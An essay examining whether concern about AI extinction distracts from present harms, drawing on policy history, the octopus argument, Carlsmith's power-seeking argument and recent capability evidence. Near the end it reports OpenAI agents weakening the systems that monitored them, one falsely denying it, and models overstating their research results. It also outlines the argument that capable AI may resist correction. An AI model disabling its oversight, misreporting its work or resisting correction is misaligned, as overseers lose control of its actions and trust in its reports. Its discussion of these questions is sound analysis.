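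In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In this case a public body dropped its focus on a present harm, bias, in favour of what it called "the most serious risks". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned".

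But those risks were mainly weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not extinction, in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are a present harm. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Fortune (2025) linked it to a push against being risk-averse about AI, and the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, talked about unleashing economic growth. Extinction talk may have helped to create an institute with a narrow remit, but it does not explain well why bias was dropped from that remit in 2025.

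American groups had a similar fear. In 2024 Data & Society, the ACLU, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and others wrote to the commerce secretary about the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency. They asked that attention to emerging concerns not overshadow well-known harms. Their letter shows that informed people thought this danger was real, but it is not evidence that the agency had abandoned work on present harms.

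American politicians acted on both subjects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, and Trump later rescinded the whole order. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues note that he vetoed it partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. Critics of extinction talk make a similar objection.

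Hanna draws the opposite lesson from SB 1047. On the podcast she said that the bill "foreclosed a lot of other policy" on discrimination, labour protections and transparency about copyright and data. She is wrong about data transparency, because Newsom signed a bill from the same session that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A bill against discrimination by automated decision systems did fail that session, which fits her account, but business groups had opposed it for reasons unrelated to SB 1047.

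The pattern continued in 2025. In May, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Deepfake pornography was on the op-ed's list of harms, and Congress acted on it at the height of the debate about superintelligence. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law covers police face searches or tenant scores, and nobody can say what legislators would have passed without the extinction statement.

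Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, about policy as well as public opinion. He thought the people working on present harms and the safety advocates had often benefited from each other's policy efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

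### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders tried to bring together concerns about present harms and extinction. He hosted a discussion at the Capitol with the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger, based in North America, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, from China. His opening remarks, transcribed in *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, began with jobs, privacy, elections and the mental health of young people who depend on chatbots. He then said that losing control of machines smarter than people could be "even more frightening", and read out the extinction statement. Tegmark later described meeting a mother whose son had died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Krueger wrote afterwards, in *On today's panel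 with Bernie Sanders*, that he hoped Sanders would reach "the parts of the left-wing that still think AI is all hype".

He did not persuade Bender and Hanna, who spent most of their May podcast on clips from the event. Hanna complained that Sanders "makes asides about actual harm happening" but gives most of his time to doom. That is a fair description of the evening, but not of his work on AI as a whole. Sanders was also campaigning for a moratorium on building data centres, and had appeared with union leaders to warn about job losses, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Maréchal had attended his press conference with labour leaders a few weeks earlier and found it "really on point", apart from a few remarks about doom.

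Bender also disputed Sanders's claim that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat. She pointed out that Chuck Schumer had organised nine forums on AI for senators, and that one was entirely about this threat. Her correction is useful, but one forum in nine hardly suggests that extinction crowded out everything else.

The three speakers also repeated Bender's older complaint about deflection. Maréchal said the panel attributed all the agency to an imagined future being and none to the people who build and profit from AI. But Sanders had blamed "the richest, most powerful people in the world" for building "a runaway train with no brakes". Bender acknowledged that Krueger, at least, sounded as if he was holding the companies to account, and thought this might be how the safety advocates had won Sanders over.

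Maréchal then turned to the common-causes argument. She said colleagues in progressive nonprofits often tell her that the two camps should work together because the policies that reduce discrimination would also reduce existential risk. She called this impossible, "because the X-risk thing is made up", and Hanna agreed completely. But an audit that protects tenants from a biased algorithm protects them whether or not the auditor also believes in existential risk. If that risk is imaginary, a shared policy does less than some of its supporters hope. Maréchal's objection is stronger against policies that address only extinction, and against events like the evening at the Capitol. If the danger is imaginary, most of those 75 minutes were wasted, even if they took nothing from anyone else.

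## Is the risk imaginary, as the op-ed says?

Bender and Hanna call the extinction scenarios "imaginary" and the machines in them a "fantasy", and much of their dispute with safety advocates depends on that judgement. Any attention to the risk is wasted if there is none, but if there is some, calling it a "distraction" assumes without argument that it deserves no attention of its own. Whether the risk is real depends on what AI systems can do and what later ones might do, so evidence about headlines, grants and statutes cannot settle it.

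### Form without meaning

Bender and Hanna call the risk imaginary because they think language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. Bender had made the full argument three years earlier in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), written with Koller (Bender and Koller, 2020). They argued that a system trained only to predict strings of text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between a linguistic form and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. They reasoned that text contains the forms but not the intentions, so no amount of it could teach the relation between the two.

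They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, vague praise is enough. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them in defence. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

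So the thought experiment predicts that a system that has learned only patterns will fail when someone needs something new from it. But this prediction covers only systems trained on text alone. In a companion example, Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on computer code without any of the programs' outputs. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward when its attempt passes a check, such as whether its code runs correctly. It is debatable whether this supplies meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but it does give the model feedback on whether its attempts worked, which the octopus lacked.

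The inference that a system can't reason because it doesn't mean anything by its words is also weak. A chess program has no communicative intentions, but it can still calculate that a sacrifice wins the queen in four moves.

### Does the danger depend on understanding?

Swoboda and colleagues divide the arguments for extinction risk into two kinds. One concerns accidents and misuse, above all people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed drug-design software, and it generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The example doesn't depend on the software understanding what it generated.

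The other argument concerns systems that pursue goals of their own. It begins with the premise that people find it hard to specify what they want, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are intermediate aims that help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a badly specified goal may resist correction. If AI also speeds up its own improvement, people may fall too far behind to regain control. The mathematician I. J. Good described that feedback loop in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument about intermediate aims in 2014.

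The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the argument a form that critics can test. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, he considered systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to represent what power would gain them. He then estimated six probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

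| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

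Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, and changing two of them can easily cut the total to a tenth or raise it several times over. But none of the steps requires consciousness or communicative intent. Bender missed this in more recent comments to *National Geographic*, which the University of Washington summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She said that algorithms bursting into consciousness and deciding to kill everyone are "not the problem I'm worried about", but that is not the problem Carlsmith describes.

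Bender could reply that an accurate model of the world is a kind of understanding, and that text prediction will never produce such a model. This is a fair reply to Carlsmith's first step, but the dispute is then about capabilities, which people can test.

### The "junk science" charge

AI models were hard to test in 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and asked it to write code that would draw a unicorn. They concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. They had not seen the training data and assumed it might include every existing benchmark, so they made up new tasks. They conceded that their approach was subjective and informal.

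OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. The company searched its training data for the exam questions, rescored the model without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat it, and a search for matching text may miss reworded questions.

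Bender and Hanna wrote that "AI doomers" cite this work, and the prominent March 2023 pause letter did. Its third footnote cites both disputed documents for the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". But for the claim that such systems could be dangerous, the Future of Life Institute cited other sources in the first footnote: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Carlsmith's report, all older than GPT-4, along with *Stochastic Parrots*. Without the two disputed documents, the letter would lose its main evidence that the danger was close, which matters a good deal for a call for an immediate pause, but it would keep its argument that there is a danger.

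### What models can do now

The doubt that AI can solve new problems is out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Claude did raise the share of those zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

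On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its library of formal mathematics certified the proof as correct in a post on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written proof checkers accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that his own check on the University of Waterloo's servers found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

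Alpöge played a large part. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *Quanta* contrasts this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

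Anthropic also shared results that an internal Claude model found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean. The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take vastly more computation against current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack's importance is theoretical, because it shows that scaling up such codes in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed. Other results strengthen the case for using less structured lattices.

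No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Aaronson (2026) made this point in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which many readers took literally. A defender of the octopus argument can say that a Lean proof is pure form, symbols that a machine checks by rule, and that Claude may have produced its share without understanding any of it. That may be true, but then a system can reason without understanding meaning, and Bender and Hanna's phrase "let alone the ability to reason" is wrong about current models. This does not prove that GPT-4 could reason in 2023.

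The gains extend to software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' "time horizons" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

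Bender and Hanna's complaints about research practice have held up better. Construct validity is still a problem, since a 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

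Secrecy persists too. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it unusual access. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

Companies and models still overstate results. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found the published result narrower than the announcement. Alpöge said his written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).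 Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. Bender and Hanna raised the same problem of recall about GPT-4.

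Observers disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little else. He argues that the proof depended on formal checking, which is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, also stresses checking, but in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. They therefore differ mainly over how much of AI research is testable. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's study suggest that important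 parts are not yet testable, while coding and optimisation clearly are.

### From capability to danger

Evidence that AI is dangerous has to include what systems do when something gets in the way of their goal, because an ability such as proving theorems does not by itself make a machine a threat. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Days later the company described two more, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In these cases the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

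None of these cases caused damage on anything like the scale in Carlsmith's fourth step, and a badly designed task may explain some of them. But in each, a capable system did get around human oversight to pursue a goal, which was hypothetical for most readers of the op-ed in 2023.

### How small a risk is worth studying?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so even a low probability of extinction deserves attention. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction, but his argument applies equally to the op-ed. Price takes commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, and he treats that as an upper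 limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species.

Suppose AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss, meaning the probability multiplied by the deaths, would be eight million lives. Research that cut this risk by one per cent would save 80,000 lives on average. Even if the chance were one in ten million, the expected loss would be 800 lives, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is half a million times that probability.

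Bender and Hanna ask those who see comprehension in language models to prove it, but Price thinks the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the risk of extinction. He compares the question to a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the burden because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would do even more harm, so he thinks those who dismiss it must show that they are almost certainly right.

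The obvious objection is that this reasoning licenses any fear, however wild, as long as the imagined disaster is big enough. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. If all that counts is the size of the reward multiplied by its probability, the victim should hand it over. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, who in this case include some of the field's leading scientists. Price adds that the probabilities they claim are "very far from tiny".

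The second answer is weak on its own, because a mugger can also claim a high probability. The first is better, though Price grants that there are major figures on both sides. Unlike the mugger's claim, the argument about AI has steps people can dispute with evidence, as they now do over time horizons and misbehaving agents. Even so, Price's principle supports studying the risk but gives little guidance on how much to spend, and it does not show that preventing extinction should take priority over preventing wrongful arrests.

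### The sceptics' case since the op-ed

Some sceptics have updated the op-ed's position. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody has observed any step in the chain from self-improvement to superintelligence to lethal misalignment in the sixty years since Good. He writes that people made every major design advance, and that progress has followed smooth curves while its cost rose sharply. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on a popular knowledge test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He also rates the danger's tractability as near zero, because no one can design rules for a machine that does not exist. This answers Price better than Pascal's mugging does, because a low bar for studying a risk helps only if study can reduce it.

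Some of this evidence was weak from the start. Scores on the knowledge test cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi calculated his smooth curve of progress from the growth in computing power and an established scaling law, not from measured performance, so it could not have shown a sudden break even if one had happened.

Other parts are now out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. El Louadi is still right that no system has improved itself without people directing the work, and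 Epoch AI's study supports him on invention. But he rated the current impact of self-improvement as "none observed", which is no longer true.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a more durable sceptical case in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

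This is very different from calling the danger imaginary. A reader can agree with all of it and still want governments to prepare for catastrophes. The argument about pace is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around a new tool, and that delay protects its staff and patients from sudden upheaval, but it does not slow someone using the same model to design a pathogen.
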